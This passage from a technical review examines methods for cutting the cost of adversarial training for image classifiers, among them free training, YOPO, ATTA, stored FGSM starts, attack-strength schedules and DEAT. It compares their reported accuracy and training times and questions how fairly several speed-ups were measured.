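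The outliers resemble the oversized filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, and a few extreme weights could plausibly curve the loss surface and make the network respond to a faint pattern. But in Pan's network, at least, the damage was spread across many layers. When he restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most, validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, well short of the 40.9% before the collapse.

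The evidence on GradAlign also conflicts. In Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255, its accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed to 0.00% in all three cases. At the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 28.9% under a stronger PGD test, with little variation over five seeds, and 20.6% under AutoAttack. If curvature causes the collapse, penalizing it directly should have prevented the collapse, so the failed runs could be evidence against that explanation. They could also be the result of a different learning rate or too small a penalty.

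## Can computation from earlier steps be reused?

Full PGD training uses each pixel gradient for a single attack step and discards the finished perturbation after one weight update. Since 2019, researchers have found several ways to reuse some of this computation. "Free" training computes the weight gradient and the pixel gradient in the same backward pass. YOPO and a later gradient-approximation method reuse one gradient for several attack steps. Other methods store each image's perturbation and continue from it in the next epoch. These methods save passes, but several of the published speed-ups also come from shorter training runs.

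### One backward pass for two updates

Free training comes from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Each pass over a batch yields two gradients, and the algorithm uses both:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

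Here τ is the learning rate. Both gradients use the weights from before the update, so the network always trains on a perturbation that is one weight update out of date.

One pass gives only one attack step, so the algorithm trains on the same batch *m* times in a row, strengthening the perturbation each time. It divides the number of epochs by *m* to keep the total computation constant. Each new batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation, even though the images are different.

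CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of 128. With *m* = 8 and a budget of 200 epochs' worth of passes, the algorithm goes through the data 25 times and makes eight passes over each batch, or 25 × 391 × 8 = 78,200 passes. Each pass updates the weights, so the run has as many updates as 200 ordinary epochs. PGD-7 training would need eight times as many passes for the same number of updates. The drawback is that the network trains on only 25 random crops of each image instead of 200.

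Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several values of *m*. The second column below assumes the same 200-epoch budget.

| Training method | Visits to the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20 test, ε = 8/255) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, *m* = 2 | 100 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, *m* = 4 | 50 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
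| Free, *m* = 8 | 25 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, *m* = 10 | 20 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 200 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With *m* = 8, free training matched PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time. Increasing *m* to 10 lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Replaying batches can hurt even without an attack, because the network may forget classes it hasn't seen for a while. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training networks with replay but no attack. Clean accuracy was above 87.25% at *m* = 16 but fell sharply for much larger values, so at *m* = 8 most of the lost clean accuracy probably comes from training on attacked images.

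On ImageNet the best *m* was smaller. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD test peaked at 43.4% with *m* = 4 and fell to 40.0% with *m* = 8, while clean accuracy dropped from 64.4% to 58.1%. At 4/255, two-step PGD training (PGD-2) beat free training by about 4 points on both measures but took 3.46 times as long. Free training nearly closed the gap when used on a larger network, ResNet-152, but took 2.4 times as long as on ResNet-50. That is still about 30% less time than PGD-2 took on ResNet-50, though the larger network would also be slower in use.

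Free training's match with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weak baseline. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared free training with early-stopped PGD training on a ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, free training with *m* = 8 reached 42.17% accuracy and PGD training reached 48.68%. Free training took 215 minutes and PGD training took 265, but the time for free training looks too high. One-step training, at two passes per batch, took 51 minutes for 110 epochs. Free training took about four times as long, which is what eight passes per batch would need over the same 110 epochs, so they seem not to have divided the number of epochs by *m*.

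Gradient reuse can also fail because of batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the current batch during training and stored averages at test time. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) trains on clean and adversarial images together. Reusing gradients made this training unstable, possibly because the attack used the stored averages while the weight update used the batch statistics. Using batch statistics for both made training accuracy suspiciously high, because the network could pick up information about the labels from the other images in the batch. Shuffling images between subsets before normalising them fixed this.

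Free training is still used. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of robust models as a source of attacks on other models, uses it for all its adversarially trained networks. Given the gap that Jia and colleagues measured, findings about these networks may not apply to PGD-trained ones.

### Freezing the deeper layers

YOPO, the method Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, exploits the fact that a perturbation reaches the rest of the network only through the first layer. Let *f₀* be the first layer and η the perturbation. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is a product of two factors:

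$$\nabla_\eta L = p \cdot \nabla_\eta f_0(x+\eta, \theta_0), \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

The factor *p* measures how the loss responds to changes in the first layer's output. Computing it requires a full pass through the network, while the other factor involves one layer. YOPO-*m*-*n* therefore works as follows:

1. Run one full pass at the current perturbation to get *p*.
2. Hold *p* fixed and update the perturbation *n* times, using only the first layer.
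3. Repeat both stages *m* times, adding up the weight gradients at the successive perturbations.
4. Update the weights once with the sum.

YOPO-5-3 changes the perturbation 15 times with about five full passes, whereas PGD-10 changes it ten times with eleven. Zhang and colleagues count *m* passes per weight update, but their formulas, read literally, need *m* + 1, because the first pass computes only *p* and the last computes only a weight gradient.

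On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-34-10, YOPO-5-3 trained in 476 minutes and reached 86.70% clean accuracy and 47.98% accuracy under a PGD-20 attack. In the same experiment, PGD-10 reached similar accuracy but took 5.7 times as long, partly because it trained for 105 epochs and YOPO for 40. Per epoch, PGD took 25.8 minutes and YOPO 11.9, a factor of 2.2, which matches the ratio of eleven passes to five. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from YOPO's fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it learns from the intermediate perturbations as well as the final one, but they didn't train PGD for 40 epochs to check.

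Their experiment with TRADES gives a fairer comparison, since every run lasted 105 epochs. Ordinary TRADES with ten attack steps took 633 minutes and reached 44.50% robust accuracy. The YOPO version took 259 minutes and reached 46.13%, with higher clean accuracy. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce this result with the published code, but training did not converge (*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*).

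The frozen *p* becomes less accurate as the perturbation moves. Like YOPO-5-3, YOPO-3-5 changes the perturbation 15 times, but it recomputes *p* only three times. Its robust accuracy was 43.04%, nearly 5 points lower than YOPO-5-3's, although it also used fewer weight gradients.

If the first layer is a plain convolution, its output is a linear function of the pixels, so the second factor in the gradient is constant. With *p* frozen, all *n* inner updates then push the perturbation in the same direction, which is equivalent to taking one step *n* times as large. Some of YOPO-5-3's advantage over PGD-5 (43.85%) could therefore come from a larger step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that step size is important when an attack takes few steps.

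### Approximating the gradient from the clean image

Gong (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation*, goes further and estimates every attack gradient from a single gradient *g* at the unperturbed image. Like YOPO, it uses no gradient from earlier weights. A second-order Taylor expansion of the loss gives

$$\nabla L(x+\delta) \approx g + H\delta$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing *H* exactly is expensive, so Gong replaces it with the product *gg*ᵀ, borrowing an approximation from least-squares fitting. The algorithm computes *g* in one pass, takes ten attack steps with the formula, and uses a second pass to update the weights.

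On CIFAR-10, the method cut training time by 30% to 60%, depending on the network. For a ResNet-50, training took 277 minutes instead of 563, clean accuracy rose from 86.60% to 87.83%, and robust accuracy under a PGD test fell from 46.26% to 44.54%. The paper doesn't report an AutoAttack test.

The approximation adds almost nothing to a one-step attack. Substituting *gg*ᵀ for *H* gives

$$g + gg^\top\delta = g\,(1 + g^\top\delta)$$

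The term in brackets is a single number, so the estimated gradient points either along *g* or directly against it. It points along *g* unless *g*ᵀδ is below −1, and each step along the sign of *g* raises *g*ᵀδ, so in practice all ten steps go the same way. Gong starts from random noise and uses steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255, so the steps add up to 10/255 before clipping. Wong and colleagues recommend a single step of that size, 10/255, for FGSM with a random start. The remaining difference is that they compute the gradient at the noisy image.

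By this reasoning, the method should take two passes per update and risk the same collapse as other one-step training. The measured times don't match that prediction. Two passes instead of eleven should save about 80% of the time. An approximate step should also take the same time for every network because the images are the same size, but Gong's took 5 milliseconds with a ResNet-18 and 31 with a WideResNet. Either the timings are imprecise or the code ran part of the network inside the attack loop, in which case the reported accuracies may not be those of the algorithm as written.

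### Carrying perturbations into the next epoch

Zheng and colleagues' method, ATTA, stores the perturbation for every training image and resumes the attack from it the next time the image is used. ATTA-K takes K new attack steps per epoch. ATTA-1 needs two passes per update, the same as FGSM training, but its perturbations build on steps from earlier epochs.

On MNIST, one new step per epoch for 40 epochs produced as much loss as a fresh 35-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps matched a fresh 12-step attack. The perturbation builds up slowly on MNIST because the budget is 0.3 and each step is only 0.01, so a pixel needs about 30 epochs to reach the limit. It builds up faster on CIFAR-10, where ATTA-1's step is about half the budget.

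Random cropping and flipping complicate the reuse. CIFAR-10 training usually pads each 32-by-32 image to 40 by 40, cuts out a random 32-by-32 window and flips some of the results. A perturbation made for one window would land on the wrong pixels in the next. ATTA keeps a perturbation for the whole padded image instead:

1. Apply the same random crop and flip to the padded image and its stored perturbation.
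2. Attack the cropped image, starting from the cropped perturbation.
3. Train on the result.
4. Undo the flip and write the new perturbation back to its place in the padded image.

Pixels outside the window keep their older values. ATTA-1's robust accuracy under a PGD-20 test was 50.96% with this bookkeeping and 42.55% without it. Training without crops and flips also kept images and perturbations aligned, but robust accuracy was only 41.64%.

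Zheng and colleagues also compared ATTA with free training and YOPO on CIFAR-10, using the same Wide ResNet-34-10 and type of GPU.

| Training method | Passes per update | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 test | PGD-100 test | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 11 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 46.77% | 2,027 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 1 | 85.54% | 47.68% | 47.22% | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | about 5 | 86.43% | 48.24% | 47.74% | 335 |
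| ATTA-1 | 2 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 48.18% | 134 |
| ATTA-10 | 11 | 83.80% | 54.33% | 52.60% | 690 |

ATTA-1 was 15 times as fast as PGD-10, but carrying perturbations forward explains only part of that speedup. ATTA-10 makes as many passes per update as PGD-10 but finished in about a third of the time, so a factor of 2.9 must come from other differences, chiefly the short 40-epoch run. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one gives the remaining factor of 5.1, close to the 5.5 expected from the number of passes.

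The gain in robustness is also less certain than the PGD-20 results suggest. When the test attack used 100 steps instead of 20, ATTA-1's lead over PGD-10 shrank from 3.9 points to 1.4. The baseline may also have been weak, since Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% robust accuracy under a stronger test than PGD-20, using a smaller network and 40 epochs of PGD-7 training.

On ImageNet at 2/255, ATTA-2 and free training with *m* = 4 had almost the same robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD test (43.6% and 43.4%). Free training had higher clean accuracy, 64.4% against 60.7%. ATTA took 97 hours on one GPU, while free training took about 50 hours on four older GPUs.

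### Stored starting points for one-step attacks

Jia and colleagues applied the same idea to catastrophic overfitting. They tracked how often the perturbations made during FGSM training caused the network to misclassify. This success rate fell sharply at epoch 20 with a zero start and at epoch 74 with a random start, and robust accuracy collapsed at the same time. Two-step PGD training, which they viewed as FGSM with an adversarial starting point, avoided the collapse. A stored perturbation could provide such a starting point without the extra pass.

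They tried three versions. FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images. FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch. FGSM-MEP also keeps a running total of each image's gradient signs, in which older epochs count for less:

$$G_{t+1} = \mu\,G_t + \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta_t, y)), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(G_{t+1})\big)$$

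Here η is the starting perturbation, *G* is the running total and μ, the weight on its previous value, is 0.3. All three versions can also add a penalty to the training loss, which discourages the network from giving different outputs at the starting perturbation and the finished one:

$$\lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_\theta(x+\eta)\big\|_2^2$$

The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using the checkpoint that did best under a PGD-10 test.

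| Starting point | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| All previous epochs (FGSM-MEP) | 43.99% | 49.00% |
| Minutes of training | 51 | 73 |

A stored start prevented the collapse over 110 epochs without any extra passes. Without the penalty, the random-start model had 0.00% robust accuracy at the end of training, while the three stored-start models had 42% to 43%. The penalty accounted for most of the remaining gain. Adding it to a random start brought robust accuracy to 46.80%, and replacing that start with the best stored one added only 2.2 points. The penalty increased the number of passes from two to about three, judging by the training times. FGSM-MEP still took only 28% as long as PGD training and slightly exceeded its robust accuracy of 48.68%.

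Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that starting from a stored perturbation helps the attack converge faster. The argument assumes that the final perturbation stays within a Euclidean distance of ε from the starting one. This would allow one pixel value to change by the full budget ε, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about ε/55 each. A one-step attack can violate this assumption by changing many values by much more than ε/55, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

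### How much memory the stored perturbations need

Reusing perturbations from earlier steps saves computation but requires storing them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so storing one perturbation for each of the 50,000 training images as 32-bit numbers takes about 614 megabytes. ATTA's padded version has 4,800 values per image and takes 960 megabytes. FGSM-MEP stores both a perturbation and a running total for each image, which takes about 1.2 gigabytes. All of these fit in a modern GPU's memory.

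Storing perturbations is harder on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, each with 150,528 values at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. One full set of perturbations takes about 770 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, or 193 gigabytes at one byte per value. Jia and colleagues therefore used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet, because it keeps a single batch of perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it reached 14.33% accuracy under a 50-step PGD test, while FGSM with a random start fell to 0.00%. Zheng and colleagues ran ATTA on ImageNet with a GPU far too small to hold a full set, so the perturbations must have been in main memory or on disk. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), a follow-up, also acknowledges that avoiding more gradient computation requires extra memory.

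### Does an old perturbation still fool a newer network?

Carrying a perturbation forward is useful only if it still works after the weights have changed. Zheng and colleagues tested this by saving a network after each of three consecutive epochs, building adversarial examples against each saved version, and trying them all on the network from the next epoch. They calculated ratios comparing the number of errors and the loss on the old and new weights. Every ratio was above 0.93, where 1 means the examples work equally well on both. Examples built against networks trained the same way but with different random seeds transferred less well, so the similarity comes from sharing a training run and not just a training method.

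These networks were trained against PGD-10, and the measurements covered a gap of at most three epochs, so the results don't show that perturbations would remain effective after a sudden collapse in one-step training.

Reuse is also riskier early in training, when the weights change fastest. Zheng and colleagues argue that perturbations from this period help little later. On CIFAR-10 they discard all stored perturbations every ten epochs and start again from small random noise, but on MNIST they never reset them.

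Old perturbations can also become less useful when the attack objective changes. The attack in TRADES aims to move the network's output away from its prediction on the clean image, and that prediction changes with the weights. When Zheng and colleagues had the attack maximise the error on the correct label instead, which stays fixed, the robust accuracy of ATTA-1 with TRADES rose from 52.08% to 54.50%.

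For one-step training, though, it isn't clear that the old perturbation has to fool the network. Jia and colleagues found that perturbations from unrelated images did almost as well as perturbations from the same image (43.30% and 43.39% without the penalty). Perturbations from unrelated images might help because adversarial perturbations for different images have something in common, or because they are better noise than uniform random values. ATTA-1 provides stronger evidence that matching perturbations to their images matters, since misaligning them reduced its robust accuracy by more than 8 points.

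Free training is least affected by staleness, because each perturbation is only one update old when the network trains on it. However, it trains on the same batch repeatedly, and *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) warns that this can make the network overfit to whichever classes dominate the batch. The paper proposes reusing gradient information across epochs instead. Spreading the attack over epochs avoids the repetition, but the network then goes through hundreds of weight updates between attack steps on the same image.

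## Should the attack grow stronger during training?

Most of the methods so far use an equally strong attack throughout training. An attack schedule changes the number of steps or the perturbation budget as training proceeds, usually from weak to strong. On CIFAR-10, schedules that add steps have cut the time for full PGD training by 28% to 76%, with no loss of robust accuracy under PGD tests. Schedules that raise the budget save little computation by themselves, because a step takes the same computation whatever the budget, but they can keep training stable when attacks are weak.

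### Why early attacks may not need to be strong

Weights change quickly early in training, so perturbations made then soon stop fooling the network. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10. They tested the finished network on images perturbed to fool its earlier weights. It classified images perturbed in the early epochs about as well as unperturbed ones. Perturbations made from epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped and the weights settled, lowered its accuracy much more.

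This doesn't prove that the early attacks were useless for training. Perturbations made against a fragile network rarely fool a robust one, whether or not they helped make it robust. In the same study, a robust network kept 86.7% accuracy on perturbations made against a separate, ordinarily trained network, compared with 87.9% on clean images. Better evidence comes from removing the early attacks and measuring the result.

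A weak attack may also be nearly as good as a strong one early in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that new networks are close to linear within the perturbation budget, so a single step finds almost the worst perturbation. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) plotted the loss around an image at epochs 1 and 10. By epoch 10 the surface was steeper, and a two-step attack no longer found a strong adversarial example.

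The saving in passes depends only on the average number of attack steps per update. If the attack grows linearly from 2 steps to 10, it averages 6, so an update takes 7 passes on average instead of the 11 needed for a constant ten-step attack, a saving of 36%. Skipping the attack for the first half of the run and using ten steps for the rest averages 5 steps, or 6 passes. Schedules with the same average can still produce models with very different robustness.

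### Training without attacks at first

Cai, Liu and Song introduced curriculum adversarial training in 2018, which gradually raises the number of PGD steps. According to Gupta and colleagues, the aim was accuracy, not speed. Cai, Liu and Song had seen robust accuracy start to fall during ordinary adversarial training, and they intended the curriculum to keep the network from overfitting to strong attacks in the early epochs.

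Delayed adversarial training, which Gupta and colleagues proposed, takes the idea further and starts with no attack at all. The network trains on clean images until its loss levels off, then switches to PGD-10 for the rest of the run. The switch comes after the first epoch *i* whose training loss *L_i* is within D% of its recent average:

$$\big|L_i - \bar L_i\big| \le \frac{D}{100}\,\bar L_i, \qquad \bar L_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W} L_{i-j}$$

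Here W is the number of earlier epochs in the average. The rule automates the switch, but someone still has to tune D and W.

On the Wide ResNet, delaying the attack cut a 155-epoch run from 14.7 hours to 7.8. Ordinary training took 2.2 hours, so these times imply a switch to adversarial training at about epoch 85. Robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD test was 47.4% with the delay and 46.5% without it, and clean accuracy was about a point higher with the delay. On a ResNet-50, the delay cut training from 6.8 hours to 3.7, with robust accuracy almost unchanged and clean accuracy 0.8 points lower.

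Robust accuracy was close to zero before the switch and rose quickly afterwards, but both clean and robust accuracy were lower if the switch came after the learning rate had dropped. A network that has converged on clean images is therefore a poor starting point, at least when the learning rate is too low for the weights to move far.

Some of the improvement in robustness may come from a weak baseline. The delayed run spent about 70 epochs under attack and the full run spent 155, so the full run had more time for robust overfitting. When Gupta and colleagues stopped both runs early, the delay looked even better, with 51.2% robust accuracy in 4.1 hours against 47.4% in 10.9 hours. But they chose when to stop using the loss on clean test images, which may not reveal robust overfitting, so the full run's robust accuracy could already have peaked before they stopped it.

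The saving was smaller in a shorter run. When they moved the learning-rate drops earlier and trained for fewer epochs, full PGD training took 9.5 hours and delayed training took 6.8, a saving of 28% instead of 47%. Robust accuracy was still almost 2 points higher with the delay. They say they roughly halved both the switch point and the run length. Shrinking both in the same proportion should have left the percentage saving unchanged, so they can't have done that exactly.

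### Adding steps and shrinking them

Amata changes the attack gradually. In epoch *t* of *T*, the number of steps and their size are

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max} - K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

The constant τ is the total distance the steps could cover without clipping. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues set it to 20/255 and raised K from 2 to 10. Training therefore begins with attacks of two steps of 10/255 each and ends with attacks of ten steps of 2/255 each. The early attacks can still reach the edge of the budget, but they compute the gradient only twice.

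Each method trained an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs. The last two columns show the running time, as a multiple of ordinary training time, and the number of passes per update.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20 test) | Seconds | Time relative to ordinary | Predicted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 0.0% | 2,100 | 1.0 | 1 |
| PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 6,913 | 3.3 | 3 |
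| PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 23,108 | 11.0 | 11 |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 14,309 | 6.8 | 7 |

Amata matched PGD-10 on both measures in 62% of PGD-10's training time, close to the 64% expected from the pass count. It also reached intermediate levels of robustness sooner, because its early epochs take the least compute. It reached 45% robust accuracy in 3,045 seconds, compared with 6,944 for PGD-10.

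The schedule may be less necessary than the PGD-2 result suggests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step training came within 2 points of PGD-10 with a suitable step size. The high clean accuracy of PGD-2 in the table suggests that its steps were too small. Two steps of 2/255, for instance, can move a pixel only 4/255 from its starting point, which is half the budget. A comparison with well-tuned PGD-2 would show whether Amata's four extra passes are worthwhile.

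The same question applies to the MNIST results. Amata with 5 to 40 steps reached 91.5% robust accuracy in 698 seconds, while PGD-20 reached 85.2% in 567 seconds and PGD-40 reached 90.6% in 1,086 seconds. Spreading the steps unevenly over training seems to have helped, since Amata was 6 points more robust than PGD-20 with only slightly more computation. However, step size may explain part of the gain. Amata enlarges its steps when it takes few of them, but if the PGD runs used the common MNIST step size of 0.01, PGD-20 could change each pixel by at most 0.2, when the budget allowed 0.3.

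### What control theory says about the schedule

Ye and colleagues treat the choice of schedule as an optimal control problem, in which one steers a system over time at the lowest total cost. The system is the network's weights, and the controls are the number of attack steps and their size. The quantity to minimise is

$$\Phi(\theta_T) + \int_0^T \gamma K_s\, ds$$

where Φ is the adversarial loss at the end of training and γ sets the price of an attack step. A classical result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, gives conditions that the best schedule must satisfy. Nobody can solve them exactly for a deep network, so Ye and his co-authors solved them for a toy problem with one weight θ and one input *x*:

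$$\ell(\theta, x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

The attacker's best choice is *x* = θ, which leaves a loss of θ²/2, so training pushes θ towards zero. As it does, the curvature of the loss in *x*, which has size 2/(θ² + 1), increases. The optimal number of steps is

$$K_t^* = \frac{2\tau}{\theta_0^2 e^{-2t} + 1}$$

where θ₀ is the initial weight. With θ₀ = 3 and τ = 5, the number of steps starts at 1, reaches 4.5 at *t* = 1 and levels off near 10. Amata replaces this curve with a straight line, which is a good approximation only near the start.

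The toy problem is better evidence for using smaller steps late in training than for using more of them. Its optimal step size is τ/K, or (θ² + 1)/2, and a single gradient step of this size takes *x* from anywhere to exactly θ, which completes the attack. The number of steps rises only because the algorithm fixes the product of step size and step count at τ. A real network has a more complicated loss surface, so extra steps may well be needed, but experiments would have to show this.

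Ye and colleagues also used the theory to score how far a schedule falls short of the best available trade-off, where lower is better. On MNIST, Amata scored 0.54 and PGD-40 1.20. These scores depend on the penalty for each step, which they set at 0.04, so a user who cared less about time would get a different ranking.

The schedule also works with gradient reuse. Ye and his co-authors applied it to free training on ImageNet by raising the number of passes over each batch from 2 to 4 during the run. The model reached 30% robust accuracy in 948 minutes instead of 1,318. This 28% saving in time is close to the 25% expected from averaging three passes instead of four. Final robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was 31.0% with the schedule and 31.3% without it, and the schedule lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

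### One-step training with a short PGD finish

Starting with a one-step attack takes only one more pass per update than starting with no attack, and the network is already partly robust when PGD begins. Catastrophic overfitting limited earlier attempts to a few epochs of one-step training, but *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* found a way to extend that phase. The paper measured robust accuracy every ten batches instead of once an epoch, and showed that even successful one-step runs sometimes collapsed and then recovered within a few batches.

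Their method helps the network recover. Every 20 batches, it tests the network with PGD on a batch of validation images. If robust accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points, the next 20 batches use PGD-10 instead of the one-step attack. This safeguard let them run one-step training for 70 epochs before switching to PGD-10, just before the learning rate dropped at epoch 75. Early stopping ended the run at epoch 78, so PGD training lasted only about eight epochs.

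This takes little compute because 70 of the 78 epochs use only 2 passes per batch and the other eight use 11. That adds up to 228 passes per batch over the whole run, 27% of the 858 that 78 epochs of PGD-10 would take. Measured training time was 24% of that for PGD training with early stopping.

| Schedule and network (CIFAR-10) | PGD steps in test | Robust accuracy, full PGD | Robust accuracy, schedule | Time saved |
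|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, then PGD-10 (Wide ResNet-28-10) | 100 | 46.5% | 47.4% | 47% |
| Linear rise from 2 to 10 steps (ResNet-18) | 20 | 47.3% | 47.6% | 38% |
| One step, then PGD-10 (ResNet-18) | 50 | 51.7% | 53.1% | 76% |
| One step, then PGD-10 (Wide ResNet-34-10) | 50 | 54.1% | 55.1% | 76% |

Of the three, the one-step warm-up saves the most and was compared with the strongest baseline. Its clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of PGD training on the ResNet-18 and slightly higher on the Wide ResNet. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced 200-class version of ImageNet, it matched PGD training's robust accuracy (21.8% and 21.6%) in 592 minutes instead of 2,100. None of these final comparisons used AutoAttack. That omission matters more for this method because it spends most of its run on an attack known to produce false robustness.

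The warm-up also used a perturbation budget of 4/255 for the first 70 epochs and 8/255 afterwards. When full PGD training used the same two budgets, its robust accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 52.1%, so the smaller early budget doesn't explain the warm-up's whole 1.4-point lead.

The delayed and one-step schedules suggest that when the strong attack starts, relative to changes in the learning rate, matters more than how many epochs it lasts. Both switch to PGD shortly before a drop in the learning rate. The one-step schedule could switch as late as the second drop, but the delayed schedule had to switch before the first, perhaps because a network trained only on clean images needs more adversarial training to become robust.

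AdvXL, a 2024 method for large image models, follows the same pattern but also reduces the compute per pass. It trains first with weak attacks on reduced inputs and then briefly with stronger attacks. If a model divides images into patches and its compute is proportional to the number of patches, halving an image's height and width cuts the compute per pass to a quarter. One-step training at that size takes the equivalent of half a full-size pass per update, whereas three-step training at full size takes four passes. An epoch of three-step training would therefore use eight times as much compute, so it makes sense to keep that stage short. Smaller images also weaken the attack, because they have fewer pixels whose small changes can add up.

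### Adding steps when the attack weakens

With a fixed schedule, someone has to choose when the attack should grow. Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training (DEAT) bases the timing on a measurement instead. *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds DEAT on free training, starting with one pass per batch and adding more during the run.

The simplest version starts with one pass over each batch and adds another every three epochs. It reaches four passes by the end of its 12 epochs and makes 30 passes over the training data in total. Free training with four passes over each batch makes 40 in ten epochs. The measured times, 5.8 and 7.8 minutes, have nearly the same ratio. Another version adds a pass whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%, but Wang and colleagues had to lower this threshold to 20% for CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the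 dataset.

They wanted a rule that needed no such adjustment, and chose the size of the pixel gradient. During each epoch, the algorithm adds up the absolute gradient values over all training images:

$$l_X = \sum_{x \in X} \big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big\|_1$$

The attack has already computed these gradients, so the sum takes almost no extra time. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train for one epoch with a single pass per batch, on images that carry only random noise, then raise the number of passes to two.
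2. After the second epoch, set a threshold of γ times *l_X*, where γ is 1 or 1.01.
3. After each later epoch, compare *l_X* with the threshold. If it is higher, add one pass per batch and reset the threshold to γ times the new *l_X*.

If the gradient at a perturbed image is small, the attack is probably near a local maximum of the loss, where the slope is flat. A large gradient means that the loss is still rising and another step could increase it further. Wang and colleagues support this with a bound that links the gradient to how sharply the loss surface can bend. Two points within the budget are at most 2ε apart, so if the gradient is zero at one and large at the other, it must change quickly in between.

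The signal is ambiguous under the ℓ∞ norm. The worst permitted perturbation often lies at the edge of the budget, where the gradient is not zero because the loss would keep rising if the perturbation could grow. A rise in *l_X* could therefore mean that the attack has weakened or that the loss has become steeper at the edge. *l_X* doesn't correct for this, although measures of convergence for single examples can.

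Wang and colleagues compared DEAT with other methods in 50-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. In these runs, they also used DEAT's trigger to choose the number of steps in PGD training, TRADES and MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-100 test) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step with random start | 81.99% | 45.77% | 40.3 |
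| Free, *m* = 6 | 82.49% | 48.16% | 122.4 |
| DEAT | 84.57% | 47.81% | 100.5 |
| PGD-7 | 80.07% | 49.03% | 158.8 |
| PGD with trigger | 80.82% | 49.12% | 144.1 |
| TRADES | 79.39% | 51.48% | 456.2 |
| TRADES with trigger | 80.26% | 51.19% | 336.1 |
| MART | 75.59% | 54.23% | 147.7 |
| MART with trigger | 83.64% | 48.98% | 52.1 |

DEAT gives a reasonable trade-off in this table. It has the highest clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is 1.2 points below that of PGD-7. Adding its trigger to another training method removes the need to choose a schedule, but the user can't know in advance how much time it will save. The trigger saved 9% of the time for PGD training, 26% for TRADES and 65% for MART, where robust accuracy fell by more than 5 points. For comparison, a fixed linear rise from 1 step to 7 would save PGD training three of its eight passes, or 38%.

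With the fast recipe from Wong and colleagues, DEAT's advantage over one-step training disappeared. DEAT reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 6.0 minutes, and one-step training reached 43.9% in 5.6 minutes. With the same architecture and type of GPU, the one-step warm-up reached a much higher 53.1% under a 50-step PGD test in 41 minutes, but it used half-precision arithmetic and DEAT's 50-epoch run may not have.

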